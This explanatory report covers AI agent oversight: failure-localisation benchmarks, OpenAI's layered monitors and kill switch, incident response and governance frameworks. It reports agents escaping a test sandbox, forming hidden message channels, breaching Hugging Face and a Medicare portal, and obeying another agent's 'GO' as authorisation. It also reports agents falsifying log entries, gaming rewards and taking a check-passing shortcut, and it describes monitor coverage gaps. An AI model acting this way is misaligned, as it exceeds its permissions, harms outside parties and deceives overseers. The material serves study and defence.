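Finding where a failed run went wrong can be hard. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) notes that a single early decision may cause the failure in a history of hundreds of steps, and that identifying that decision may take expert knowledge. Two benchmarks from 2025, TRAIL and Who&When, began testing whether language models could find such errors. Who&When has 184 failed runs, averaging 22 steps each.

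*LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,140 failed runs, averaging 156 steps, from software, command-line, travel-planning, customer-service and web tasks. The task is to identify the earliest step that introduced a decisive error that was never repaired. In half the runs, at least 48 more steps followed that step.

In one example, an agent planning a trip recorded a nightly room price as the total for two nights. A later check corrected the budget for food and activities but not the lodging total, and the mistake carried through every later step. A model looking for the fault has to trace the wrong total back past the step where the agent appeared to fix its budget.

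Zhang and colleagues compared six methods, all using the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash:

| Method | Exact step found | Within five steps |
|---|---|---|
| Read the whole log at once | 7.6% | 19.9% |
| Read it step by step | 5.3% | 16.9% |
| Repeatedly choose the half with the error | 3.4% | 13.3% |
| FALAT: trace dependencies between steps | 2.8% | 12.5% |
| ECHO: combine several analyses by vote | 13.2% | 24.7% |
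| RCTA: retrieve suspect steps and earlier instructions | 24.1% | 37.4% |

Repeated halving does badly partly because one wrong choice makes the search fail. A 156-step log takes about seven choices, and if each were right 62% of the time, the search would succeed in only about 3.5% of cases.

Zhang and colleagues' RCTA method first uses summaries to find suspicious passages, then returns to the original text. It also retrieves the instructions that one agent gave another and checks whether the error was already in them, which is a practical reason to record these instructions word for word. The evidence that this step helps is weak, though. On a 200-run subset, removing the instructions lowered accuracy from 28.0% to 24.5%, a difference that could be due to chance.

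Stronger models did better but still missed the exact step in most cases. On the same subset, GPT-5.6 Sol found it in 17.0% of cases when it read the whole log at once and in 30.0% with RCTA. The best result for any model was 31.5%. The methods other than RCTA scored between 30.4% and 36.4% on Who&When, and between 2.8% and 13.2% on the full LongRCA set. Log length probably contributes to the gap, but the two sets also contain different kinds of work.

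People also find this hard. When two annotators independently labelled the same run, they chose the same step only 40.3% of the time, and 38.1% of the paired labels were more than 20 steps apart. Two experts then settled the disagreements, and the team discarded 60 unclear cases. A reasonable person might therefore have given some of the models' "wrong" answers.

Investigators can best use a model's answer as a place to start reading. The answer would be less useful for live monitoring, because the benchmark gave the models complete runs that had all failed. A live monitor has only the run so far, which may contain no error.

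### OpenAI's monitoring arrangement

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into another company's systems. The following month, OpenAI described a monitoring system for its most capable models. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), earlier monitoring had focused on agents used inside the company and on its largest training runs, and did not cover every run in which a model used tools.

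In the new system, classifiers inspect the model's internal activity at every token it produces and pass possible problems to automated investigators, which use progressively more computing power. The investigators check the agent's tool use, any available reasoning and the full sequence of activity for unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour and attempts to defeat safeguards.

OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system flagging concerning activity. For a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity if they can't confirm a false alarm within another 30 minutes. Because the first 30 minutes start only when the system flags the activity, an hour or more could pass between the agent's action and the pause. That may be soon enough for an intrusion that develops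 over days, but it would not have helped PocketOS.

OpenAI puts the monitoring overhead at roughly 20% of the inference compute (the computing power used to run the models) being monitored, with large differences between workloads. As a rough comparison, the report agent's 200-step run costs about $11 in input, and having the same model read the full log once costs $3.20, or 29% of that. Without cheaper early stages, even one such reading would exceed OpenAI's figure.

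NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents From Taking Unauthorised Actions* covers an update that OpenAI published on 29 October. The system now has four layers, and they combine several of the ways of reading described above:

1. Classifiers screen the model's internal activity. They favour catching too much over missing something, and a random 5% of what they clear goes on to the next layer anyway.
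2. A model reads the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and tool use.
3. An investigating agent can read the full transcript across context windows and run code to test what happened.
4. For sensitive work, another investigation compares the transcript with network logs and other outside evidence.

The most important training runs and the company's internal coding agents go straight to the second layer of review. This review happens at the end of each turn and whenever an agent summarises its context, which addresses some of the risk of losing information at that point. High-priority alerts typically reach staff within 15 minutes.

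The 5% sample is more useful for measuring what the classifiers miss than for catching it. In the example with a million runs, the first monitor missed 10 bad ones. A 5% sample of the cleared runs would contain about 49,500 runs, with an average of 0.5 bad runs among them. Over many months, such samples could show whether the classifiers overlook some kind of behaviour entirely.

### Does monitoring at scale exist?

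Srikumar and Nguyen wrote in July that there is no mature infrastructure for monitoring agents at scale. They argue that regulators and safety experts assume a capacity that banks and hospitals lack. Companies would need to pay for logging, collect records from several suppliers, run other models to detect problems, and employ people expert enough to judge the alerts.

OpenAI's monitoring arrangement is the strongest evidence on the other side. When the company replayed the July incident through its new monitors, it found that they would have raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped, more than 30 hours before the other company's systems were breached. In September, during a live training run, the system detected within 15 minutes that a model had reached the internet from a supposedly isolated environment, and a person began reviewing the case three minutes later.

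The September case is the better evidence, because OpenAI had strengthened its monitors after the July incident and so knew what the replay contained. A Spanish-language article, Diario TI's *OpenAI*, says the replay was the company's own reconstruction and had no published independent validation. It also reports that the misalignment monitors were not active during the July evaluations, a gap in coverage that a better detector alone would not have fixed.

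Coverage has remained incomplete since then, according to the best outside estimate. CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system* reports METR's October estimate that the monitoring system could cover only about 75% to 94% of traffic from OpenAI's internal agents running on GPT-5.5 or comparable and stronger models. Diario TI writes that the system described a week later covers all internal Codex traffic. The two statements may refer to different dates or define traffic differently. If a monitor covers 75% of all runs and catches 90% of the bad runs among them, it catches 67.5% of all bad runs, assuming bad runs are equally common among the runs it doesn't cover.

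METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small "rogue deployments", meaning groups of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could not have made those deployments highly robust. METR had unusual access to private information, though the companies could redact material or withdraw without public notice. The assessment predates OpenAI's August changes, so it provides little evidence about the present system.

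Monitoring that works today may not keep working. Part of OpenAI's system reads the model's written reasoning, and this works less well for GPT-6 Astra, according to a company statement quoted in *astra is hard to monitor*, a post on the forum LessWrong. If later models show similar declines, OpenAI expects that it will soon be much less confident that it can detect many kinds of misbehaviour. To avoid rewarding models for hiding misconduct, it now leaves a model's training reward unchanged when a monitor flags its behaviour, according to NDTV Profit.

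On this evidence, Srikumar and Nguyen are right about most organisations, but at least one developer, OpenAI, has a working system that covers much of its own activity. Unlike its customers, OpenAI can inspect its models' internal activity, controls most of the relevant logs, and can page the engineers who run the system. NDTV Profit reports that the version for some outside customers can pause a conversation where the setup supports it, but doesn't routinely send flagged cases to OpenAI's human reviewers, so customers have to provide their own. OpenAI's August statement doesn't include rates of missed cases or false alarms, so outsiders can't work out how many bad runs go undetected.

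Srikumar and Nguyen recommend that companies match the amount of monitoring to each agent's risk. They cite Anthropic's filters for policy violations in model outputs, whose computing overhead fell from 23% to about 1% after the company began running a light check on everything and a more intensive one only on suspicious cases. Judging a long run is harder than judging a model's output, so the overhead of monitoring agents may not fall as much. Srikumar and Nguyen also respond to the objection that companies should restrict agents instead of monitoring them. They argue that monitoring is needed for failures nobody predicted, because restrictions only work against predicted ones.

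A monitor also needs a definition of what the agent may do. Chetan Arora of Monash University told The Indian Express that a monitoring system can only be as good as the boundary it checks against. Arora expects current systems to miss slow, persistent attempts, coordination among several agents, changes to an agent's own logs, and the use of a permitted tool for an unintended purpose. One warning sign Arora recommends checking for is an agent that is refused access and then tries another way, which is simple to detect from a complete record.

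For the report agent, a program could check every action for refused access and for contact with outsiders after the agent had read customer data. A model would then read the full history of only the runs the program flagged. If the program flagged 20 of the company's 400 daily runs, the reading would cost $64 a day, instead of $1,280 for all 400. The company would also need the model to read a few randomly chosen runs in full to find out what the program had missed.

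## Stopping an agent, repairing the damage and investigating

In the September case described earlier, OpenAI's monitoring caught the problem quickly. NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work* reports that the automatic shutdown failed, which left staff unsure whether the run should have stopped at all. Someone shut it down manually about two and a half hours later.

### Who may stop a run

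An operator has to decide before deployment who may stop the agent. The rule can permit stops freely, because an unnecessary one usually costs little. Suppose a false alarm costs the company $200 in delay and staff time, while an email that leaks customer names would cost $50,000. If stopping the run would prevent the leak, it is worth doing whenever the chance of a leak is above 0.4%. For the quarterly-report agent, the manager, the on-call engineer and the monitoring program could each be allowed to stop a run without consulting anyone. Interrupting an agent halfway through moving a database is more expensive, so its operator should define points at which it can stop safely.

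People also need a rule for doubtful cases. Under OpenAI's 30-minute rule, described earlier, responders pause the activity unless they can show that a severe alert is false, so they can act without proof of harm. OpenAI is also working on a way to end evaluations automatically if nobody responds to an alert, according to its technical report on the July incident. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) states that the end goal is fully autonomous shutdown for severe problems.

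### Stopping between steps or during one

In November 2026, OpenAI announced Control Room, a central system that can stop any job on its research infrastructure. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, the system halts a job's model output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) explains how it works. Every job has an identifier, and whenever a job requests output from a model, the software that runs the model checks with Control Room whether the job may continue. After a stop order, the software refuses the request. The delay of up to 35 seconds comes from a cache that handles the volume of these checks. If Control Room itself fails, the software refuses every request, so an outage would halt research rather than leave agents running unchecked.

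This kind of stop prevents the agent from choosing another action but doesn't interrupt one already under way. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* points out that the program around the model may keep running after it loses access to the model. Suppose the report agent has started a script that changes 10,000 customer records one at a time. The script needs no further model output, so it will change all of them unless somebody kills it or cuts its connection to the database.

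Interrupting an action can itself cause damage. If a script that updates 10,000 database records saves each one separately, stopping it halfway leaves 5,000 new records and 5,000 old ones, which may be harder to work with than either complete set. If the script makes all its changes in a single transaction, the database discards them when the connection breaks. The operator therefore has to decide for each tool whether a stop should interrupt it or let it finish. There is little time to interrupt an email, since a mail server usually accepts a message within seconds.

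Hugging Face, whose systems OpenAI's agents entered in July, counted roughly 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. At that average rate of about five a minute, agents would take about three actions in 35 seconds, 150 in 30 minutes and more than 700 in two and a half hours. The rate was higher during bursts of activity, and the PocketOS agent did its damage with a single call.

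The 35 seconds also start only when the stop order arrives, after somebody has noticed the problem and decided what to do. CIOL notes that OpenAI has published no independent test results for Control Room, and no figures on how often it has stopped jobs or how many of those stops were false alarms.

### What a stop has to reach

Closing the report agent's window may end only the loop that the manager can see. A full stop has five parts:

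1. Block new model calls and new sub-agents for the whole job. In the earlier example with 13 agents, stopping the first leaves 12 running. A recursive shutdown stops an agent, then every agent it started, then every agent those started. The surrounding program needs a record of which agent started which, and it has to block new ones first, or a surviving agent could start replacements. A shared job identifier makes this simpler, because one refusal covers every model call made under it. It misses any sub-agent that runs under a different identifier.

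2. Revoke credentials. This includes the agent's own credentials and any that it created, found or passed to another agent. Some services check a credential only at login, so the operator also has to end sessions that are already open.

3. Cancel whatever is waiting. The mail server will send an email scheduled for tomorrow morning even if no agent is running by then. Other examples are queued tasks, the scheduled job that starts the agent each quarter, and approval requests that somebody might still grant.

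4. Save the evidence before cleaning up. Deleting the sandbox also deletes the script that the agent ran there. The operator should first copy the sandbox, the context window, the memory files and the logs to a place the agent cannot reach.

5. Check that the stop worked. Somebody should try the old credentials and watch the logs of the outside systems for new actions. The agent's own log is not enough, since it may simply have stopped recording.

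Even a complete stop applies only within the company because, as Reid and colleagues put it, an organisation has no unilateral reach beyond its own boundary. If the report agent has asked the accounting firm's agent to check some figures, the company can only ask the firm to stop that work. It helps to have the name and telephone number of someone at the firm who can stop it.

### What the company can undo

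Reversal returns something to its earlier condition, while compensation is a new action, such as a refund, that makes up for some of the harm. Database engineers use compensation when a long operation fails partway through and its earlier steps are already final. They compensate for the completed steps in reverse order, for example by cancelling a delivery and then refunding the payment.

| What the agent did | Can the company reverse it? | What may remain |
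|---|---|---|
| Saved a draft in the shared folder | Yes, by deleting it | Copies that colleagues made |
| Changed customer records | Usually, from a backup or from old values in the log | Decisions that staff based on the wrong records |
| Wrote a false note in its memory | Yes, from an earlier version | Reports that relied on the note |
| Exposed a password | No, but a new password makes the old one useless | Anything somebody did with it first |
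| Paid an invoice twice | No, but the supplier can refund it | A dispute if the supplier refuses |
| Emailed customer names to the accountant | No | Every copy outside the company |

Restoring a database does not restore the agent's memory, because the two are stored separately. Suppose the manager has not yet narrowed the report agent's write access. On Tuesday morning the agent merges 300 customer accounts that look like duplicates and writes in its notes that the customer total fell by 300. At noon the manager finds that the accounts belonged to separate customers and restores Monday night's backup. This brings back the 300 accounts but leaves the agent's note in place. On its next run, the agent may subtract 300 from a total that is already correct, or merge the accounts again.

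Restoring the backup also erases whatever the sales staff entered on Tuesday morning, which is 60 edits at 20 an hour for three hours. Restoring only the affected accounts would avoid this, provided the log holds their old values.

Erasing all of the agent's memory would cause a different problem, because the agent may resend a report if its notes no longer record that the report went out. A safer method is to restore the notes to the version from before the run, start with an empty context window, and add a dated entry listing which effects of the run remain and which the manager has reversed.

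An email to the accountant cannot be repaired in this sense. The message is on the accounting firm's server, where the company has no right to delete anything. Some mail systems let a sender withdraw a message, but only from colleagues in the same organisation, and the accountant may already have read or forwarded it. The company can ask the firm to delete the file and confirm this in writing, and it can tell the customers. A simple precaution is to hold every external email in an outbox for ten minutes, so that stopping the agent within that time can also cancel the email.

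### Restarting

Before restarting the agent, the operator needs to know what caused the failure and whether the stopped run left anything behind. The agent should get new credentials, a clean sandbox and notes that somebody has checked. The team can then recreate the situation with dummy data to see whether the agent repeats the failure. For its first real run, the agent could have read-only access.

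The person waiting for the report should not approve the restart. Singh (2026), in *Detecting AI Agent Failures Is Not Enough to Govern Them*, warns that people may treat the repair of a broken service as reason enough to carry on, without considering what the failure means for the work as a whole. Singh wants a safety team to assess the findings of research and security staff, with the authority to demand further changes or refuse a restart, and wants the company to record its reasons. For OpenAI's largest projects, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which the company published in September, similarly argues for requiring structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues.

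### The July 2026 incident

OpenAI was testing how well several models could hack, with some of its usual safeguards switched off so that the results would show what the models could do. Each agent was supposed to work alone and without internet access. But the agents all used the same service for installing software, and they found ways to leave messages for each other there and to reach the internet through it. They eventually broke into parts of the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. The dates below come from OpenAI's two accounts of the incident.

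| Date | What happened | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using the messages and reaching the internet | The leaders of the July response were unaware of the messages |
| 27 June | A security alert led responders to the evaluation and the messages | On-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop |
| 4–7 July | Heavy agent activity made the shared service fail | Staff rebuilt it, closed the weakness they had found and resumed the evaluations |
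| 8 July | Agents began exchanging messages and reaching the internet again | None |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face's systems | Hugging Face disclosed a breach on 16 July |
| 19 July | An alert flagged unusual activity inside OpenAI | Staff began stopping the evaluations, and connected them to Hugging Face the next day |

OpenAI had three chances to stop the agents before they reached Hugging Face. Singh says the warnings were missed because they were split among groups that each dealt with their own problem. An evaluation researcher saw odd behaviour in a transcript, a security system registered suspicious activity, and an infrastructure team had a service that kept failing. The alert of 19 July concerned later activity against OpenAI's own systems. The company says this activity played no part in the Hugging Face breach.

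The July restart also shows the limits of repairing one system. Rebuilding the service erased the agents' messages, but the main model had been in training while agents were already using such messages. Its agents set up a new message exchange within about a day after the evaluations resumed. On 19 July, agents based on another model found keys and code that earlier agents had left in shared storage and used them to regain administrator access.

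The shutdown took several steps over more than a week. In the first hours of 20 July, responders removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created, disabled 311 storage areas that agents had used for messages, and ended six processes that agents had started. They then blocked the evaluation from running and cut the test environment's network access. By 23 July, staff had reported that every job using that family of models was shut down, but they later found another version of the model still in use and stopped it on 29 July.

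OpenAI gives several reasons for the agents' behaviour. Many of the tasks may have been impossible. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any of its models, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages came from that group. Training had also rewarded some forms of cheating, and OpenAI believes that training agents to work in teams led them to communicate where they shouldn't. In one case, an agent held back because it had no authority to act against an outside company's systems. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as authorisation. An approval gate doesn't work if agents can write to the channel it takes approvals from.

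OpenAI's monitors did not cover these evaluations. The company now requires them whenever a model at or above the level of GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in training or evaluation. It has also tightened the isolation of its test environments and is training models to stop when a task is broken. It is specifying who may pause activity, isolate systems, notify outsiders and approve a restart. The main model is in restricted storage.

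### The objection to "rogue agents"

News reports often described the agents as "going rogue". Singh objects that this phrase blames the breach on the agents' autonomy and obscures OpenAI's responsibility for the conditions that allowed it. The company chose to run the tests with reduced safeguards and without its monitors, and its staff let the evaluation continue after a warning.

One of OpenAI's own experiments supports this objection. When the company repeated the evaluation with the instructions and surrounding software from its coding product, the tendency to break into outside infrastructure could fall to less than 1% of its earlier level. These preliminary results suggest that conditions under OpenAI's control made a large difference.

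Conditions don't fully explain what the agents did, since some read the same messages and declined to take part. In Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, Ajeya Cotra of METR, one of the outside investigators, says that focusing only on securing test environments is a "losing battle", because more capable agents with the same motives will find new holes. OpenAI is still responsible, because it also trained the models. The company writes that the incident should never have happened and that its weak response to early signs contributed to it.

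### What outside investigators could establish

Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI and published their findings in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). About 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face.

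The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. They had already found a way to produce the answers, but they expected the scoring program to check how they had obtained them. OpenAI's version of the program made no such check, so the agents gained nothing from the attack.

The agents also looked for ways to falsify the records of their actions. About 7% of the transcripts contained false entries, all of them small tests that were easy to spot. METR found no larger falsification but could not rule it out, which is another reason to keep logs that agents cannot alter.

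The investigation had other limits. The three researchers had about 1,300 transcripts, many millions of tokens long, and relied on AI agents to read most of the material. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. METR noticed no lies in the agents' analysis but isn't confident it would have detected them. It did catch ordinary errors, including a draft chart that left out a large amount of data.

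OpenAI set the scope of METR's report and excluded its own investigation and planned repairs, so the report does not establish whether the company handled the warnings well. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information, although METR states that OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions except where the report says so. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 of free computing credits. METR stands by its findings but admits it considered how a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators.

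Platformer notes that nobody required OpenAI to publish this much detail and that it gave the researchers access voluntarily. METR wants a more regular process. As The Decoder describes the proposal, companies would log every incident in which an agent acts against its users' or developers' intentions, and independent researchers would lead or closely review the investigation of the worst ones. These outside researchers could run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for earlier signs of the same behaviour. A full investigation could take months, so a narrower one could establish the basic facts first.

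OpenAI has since moved partway towards this. In November, it signed agreements for METR and three other organisations to assess its models and safeguards. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the assessors can get access to source code, training data, monitoring systems and staff, depending on the assessment.

*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, a post by thezvi, gives the terms for one of them, Apollo Research. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information but not merely unfavourable findings, and Apollo may explain how any removal affects its conclusions. Apollo cannot publish what employees say unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Thezvi welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September.

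### Telling those affected

Before OpenAI made contact, Hugging Face had noticed its intruders, but the Australian government had not noticed a breach of its own systems. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from documents released to parliament. On 19 June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent was researching medical spending. It failed to get non-public data from one Australian health agency, then broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had read patient records. *Albanese calls OpenAI agent's Medicare breach 'unacceptable'* (Jose and Thomas, 2026) reports that the portal held only aggregated figures.

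OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, 54 days after the breach, following a review of billions of past agent runs. The company notified Services Australia, the Australian agency responsible, on 10 September, 29 days later and 83 days after the breach. OpenAI attributed the 29-day delay to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'*.

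Better monitoring could have shortened the first period, but the second depended on a human decision. Until the notice arrived, Services Australia had no reason to look for the weakness the agent had used, which anyone else could have found. Its staff confirmed the weakness on 15 September, 88 days after the breach.

OpenAI emailed the notice to a mailbox meant for security tips from the public, where staff first saw it about 35 hours later. The news reached the prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator nine days after the email. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, criticised the delay and the choice of mailbox, but also wanted to know why the government's own systems had not detected the breach. He announced the breach on 24 September.

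A company can avoid much of this delay by giving notice before it has a full explanation. If the report agent sends customer names to the wrong firm, the manager could call a named person there the same day. The manager needs to say which email it was, what it contains and what the firm should do with it. The manager can explain why the mistake happened once somebody has read the logs.

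## Assigning responsibility and testing whether the controls work

Customers whose names reach an outsider will want to know who is responsible. At least five parties contributed to the report agent's email, but none of them chose the whole sequence of steps that led to it.

### Who controls what

The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from the Singapore government's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), maps the companies behind an agent. The table applies a simplified version of that map to the report agent.

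| Party | What it controls | What it could have changed |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | The model's training and what it tends to refuse | How readily the model sends customer names to an outsider |
| Agent builder | The loop, the memory, the logs and the approval settings | Whether the program can hold an email for approval |
| Tool provider | What each credential allows and what the tool records | Whether the mail service can restrict recipients |
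| Deploying organisation | The agent's purpose, its permissions and who supervises it | Whether one agent can both read customer names and send email |
| User | The request and the answer to any approval prompt | Whether anyone checked the distribution list |

One company can fill several of these roles. The manager's company, for example, is both builder and deployer if it wrote the agent itself. IMDA holds that organisations that deploy agents, and the people who oversee those agents, remain accountable for what the agents do. It advises these organisations to set terms for security, performance and data protection in their supplier contracts, and to reconsider the deployment if gaps remain.

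Companies also have to divide responsibility internally. In one of IMDA's case studies, PwC Singapore uses three agents to draft sections of internal reports. A named owner is accountable for how staff use the system, a risk team advises on controls, the team that built the system handles model updates, and specialists approve each draft before anyone relies on it.

This division works well when a failure has one obvious cause, such as a bug that makes the mail server deliver to the wrong address. The report email had no single obvious cause. The database returned rows to an authorised account, the agent took the recipients from its notes, and the mail server delivered a valid message. Each party could show that its part worked as agreed. The PocketOS deletion was similar, since four companies each contributed to it.

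Sometimes the parties' controls don't fit together. In one example from *When Agents Act Unwatched*, a policy team requires approval for messages, but the interface requests it only after delivery. In another, a tool provider carries out a change but doesn't keep the identifier an auditor would need to trace it.

### Delegated discretion

In *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh (2026) explain why agents strain the usual division of responsibility. People have long delegated actions to machines, such as relying on an airbag in a crash. With an agent, they also delegate discretion, the judgment about which procedure to follow. The manager who asks for a quarterly report leaves the agent to decide whether to look into refunds, which websites to read and, in the original set-up, who receives the result.

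The main evidence comes from a biology laboratory that was testing agents on its own work. One task was to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and off. The lab averages the speeds for each fly and then averages across the flies. One agent instead used a single fly to represent the whole group. That fly happened to move at close to the average speed, so the answer passed the automatic check. The researchers discovered the shortcut only when they reviewed how the agent had reached its answer. A scientist who published that result would have been responsible for a method the agent had chosen.

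Passi and Singh argue that people can oversee an agent only if they know what it can and cannot do, see what it is doing, can control it, and can intervene in time. In the systems they observed, builders mostly provided ways to intervene, because a confirmation prompt is easier to add than a usable account of the agent's work. They cite a test in which five cooperating agents exchanged 90 messages totalling 7,230 words to answer one question about the birthplaces of US presidents.

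A person who is formally responsible but lacks these conditions takes the blame for failures that others helped cause. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone". The manager would be one after approving the email from a one-line prompt. Passi and Singh therefore want builders and deployers to share responsibility for making oversight possible. Deployers should specify who can halt an agent, revoke its credentials, demand a rerun or contest a result, and give those people the time and training to do it.

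The laboratory cases show how such failures happen, but not how often. Passi argues in *Agentic AI has a Human Oversight Problem* that effective human oversight of agents is currently infeasible. That is too strong as a general claim. The laboratory caught the error with the flies, although only after the run, and there is much less to oversee when an agent is narrowly limited.

The contrary view is that existing duties on deployers are enough. A company must protect its customers' data whether an employee or an agent sends the email, even if nobody foresaw the sequence of steps. Singapore's government takes a similar position. The Business Times' *Existing guidelines apply to agentic AI risks; government reviewing safeguards* reports that the minister Tan Kiat How told parliament in October 2026 that existing regulations and risk-management processes apply to agents, but that the government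 was reviewing how to strengthen them. CNA's *Singapore studying stronger safeguards for high-risk AI uses* reports that Tan's colleague Josephine Teo had said a day earlier that high-risk uses might need more, including independently verifiable evidence that safety measures work.

Under existing duties, the customers can hold the deploying company to account because it combined the permissions. They don't need to work out which of five parties made the decisive mistake. But these duties don't give the company access to the builder's logs or let it narrow the tool provider's credentials. A large company can demand both before it signs a contract. A small one often has to accept the supplier's terms, which leaves it responsible for risks it can't see or change.

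### Singapore's framework

In December 2023, OpenAI published *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, an early statement of how to manage agents. In January 2026, Singapore launched its framework for organisations that deploy agents. IMDA released version 1.5 of the framework on 20 May, after feedback from more than 60 companies, and updated it on 5 June. The framework's four dimensions are the same as in January.

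| Dimension | What IMDA asks for | Added since January | What has no measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assess and limit risks first | Suitable tasks, minimal access, and an identity for each agent tied to a person, department or supervising agent | System complexity and outside suppliers as risk factors | How much remaining risk is acceptable |
| Make people accountable | Clear duties, and approval for high-stakes or irreversible actions | Tracking how often reviewers reject or change actions, and how fast they decide | What rate or speed is acceptable |
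| Use technical controls | Enforced limits, tests of whole runs, gradual release and monitoring | Advice on choosing controls, and reviews after changes | What score an agent must reach |
| Help users act responsibly | Information, training and a human contact | A warning that staff may forget how to work without the agent | How much skill staff must retain |

The new version also covers risks that arise between agents. For instance, pricing agents at competing companies might observe each other's prices and settle on higher ones without being told to cooperate.

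Several recommendations apply to the report agent. IMDA lists sending communications among the irreversible actions that may need approval. If the approver can't be reached, the program should refuse the action. Users generally should not be able to give an agent more access than they have themselves. IMDA also prefers access controls to prompts, for the reasons given earlier.

The weakest part is how organisations should judge their reviewers. IMDA warns that a low rejection rate may mean that reviewers approve requests without thinking. But if one request in 100 is bad, a perfect reviewer rejects 1% of requests, the same rate as a careless reviewer who rejects one in 100 at random and approves 99% of the bad ones. To tell the two apart, the organisation has to plant some bad requests.

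The case studies have a similar gap. Dayos, an automation company, sorts requests to its IT department into three levels. An agent handles 60% of them without an engineer, another 30% need an engineer's approval, and the agent isn't allowed to handle the remaining 10%. A reviewer audits a sample of the automatic decisions every two weeks. The case study reports that the company saves $121,000 a year in licence fees, but it doesn't give the number of errors the audits found.

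The consultancy Knovel Engineering's test of a property company's agent is a better model for checking a control. Knovel used seven accounts with different access rights across four business areas. It asked indirect questions about data that an account was not supposed to see, then compared the answers with those given to authorised accounts. The case study does not report how often the agent leaked data.

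Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* notes that compliance is voluntary, though organisations remain legally accountable for their agents. A company can therefore say it follows the framework without having to pass any test.

Singapore has since made testing easier. In October it released a guide with four steps: identify the risks, design tests, analyse the results and logs, and keep monitoring and retesting. The Straits Times' *Singapore launches new tool kit to help firms test AI agents* reports that the guide covers which tools an agent used, what data it accessed, whether it stayed within its permissions, and whether the safeguards worked. A foundation owned by IMDA also accredited its first five outside testing firms. According to AsiaOne's *No single safeguard is sufficient* (2026), accreditation lasts a year and covers only specific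 skills. It is evidence of a firm's competence and does not show that any agent is safe.

The country's public sector is also developing a register that links each agent to the officers responsible for it. AsiaOne's *Who answers for AI agents?* (2026) reports that a member of parliament proposed a registry that would let other parties verify an agent's identity and authority. The government supports the aim but hasn't decided whether a national registry is needed.

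### The European Union's duties

Unlike Singapore's framework, the EU's AI Act is binding. It sets separate record-keeping and human oversight duties for AI systems it classes as high-risk. These duties were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but an amendment known as the AI Omnibus entered into force six days earlier and postponed them. Leaseurope gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices. The National Law Review warns companies not to read the delay as a general pause in European AI regulation.

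The duties fit agents only in part, because the high-risk category depends mainly on a system's use. The stand-alone group includes AI used in employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. An agent that screens job applicants would probably be covered, but the report agent probably would not, even though it can read customer data and send email.

A single request can also move an open-ended agent into a different risk category. If the manager asks the report agent to rank the sales staff for promotion, the agent is doing an employment task that nobody assessed when the company deployed it. A company that relies on its agent being outside the high-risk category needs a control that blocks such requests.

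Even where the duties apply, a company could keep a log and appoint an overseer without giving that person a chance to stop a harmful action. *When Agents Act Unwatched* proposes checking a company's claims about its controls against individual actions. If the company claims human oversight, there should be a point at which somebody can intervene before the harm occurs.

### Following one action through seven stages

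The paper's test follows a single consequential action from the original request to any later complaint. It asks a question at each stage:

1. Permission: who authorised the action, and how far did that authority extend?
2. Action: which step actually changed something?
3. Trace: what evidence connects the request to the effect?
4. Checkpoint: where could someone still have stopped it?
5. Validation: who or what checked the action, using evidence that didn't come from the agent?
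6. Recovery: who can undo or repair the effect, and how quickly?
7. Contestation: how can an affected person challenge the action and get a remedy?

The researchers recorded how clearly each of 63 public sources about agents described each of these stages. The sources were 46 research papers and 17 other documents, such as technical manuals and governance frameworks.

| Stage | Clear | Partial | Unclear | Absent |
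|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permission | 17 | 38 | 8 | 0 |
| Action (tools used) | 40 | 15 | 8 | 0 |
| Trace | 37 | 23 | 3 | 0 |
| Checkpoint | 6 | 40 | 12 | 4 |
| Independent validation | 4 | 36 | 20 | 2 |
| Recovery | 2 | 38 | 20 | 2 |
| Contestation | 1 | 28 | 31 | 3 |

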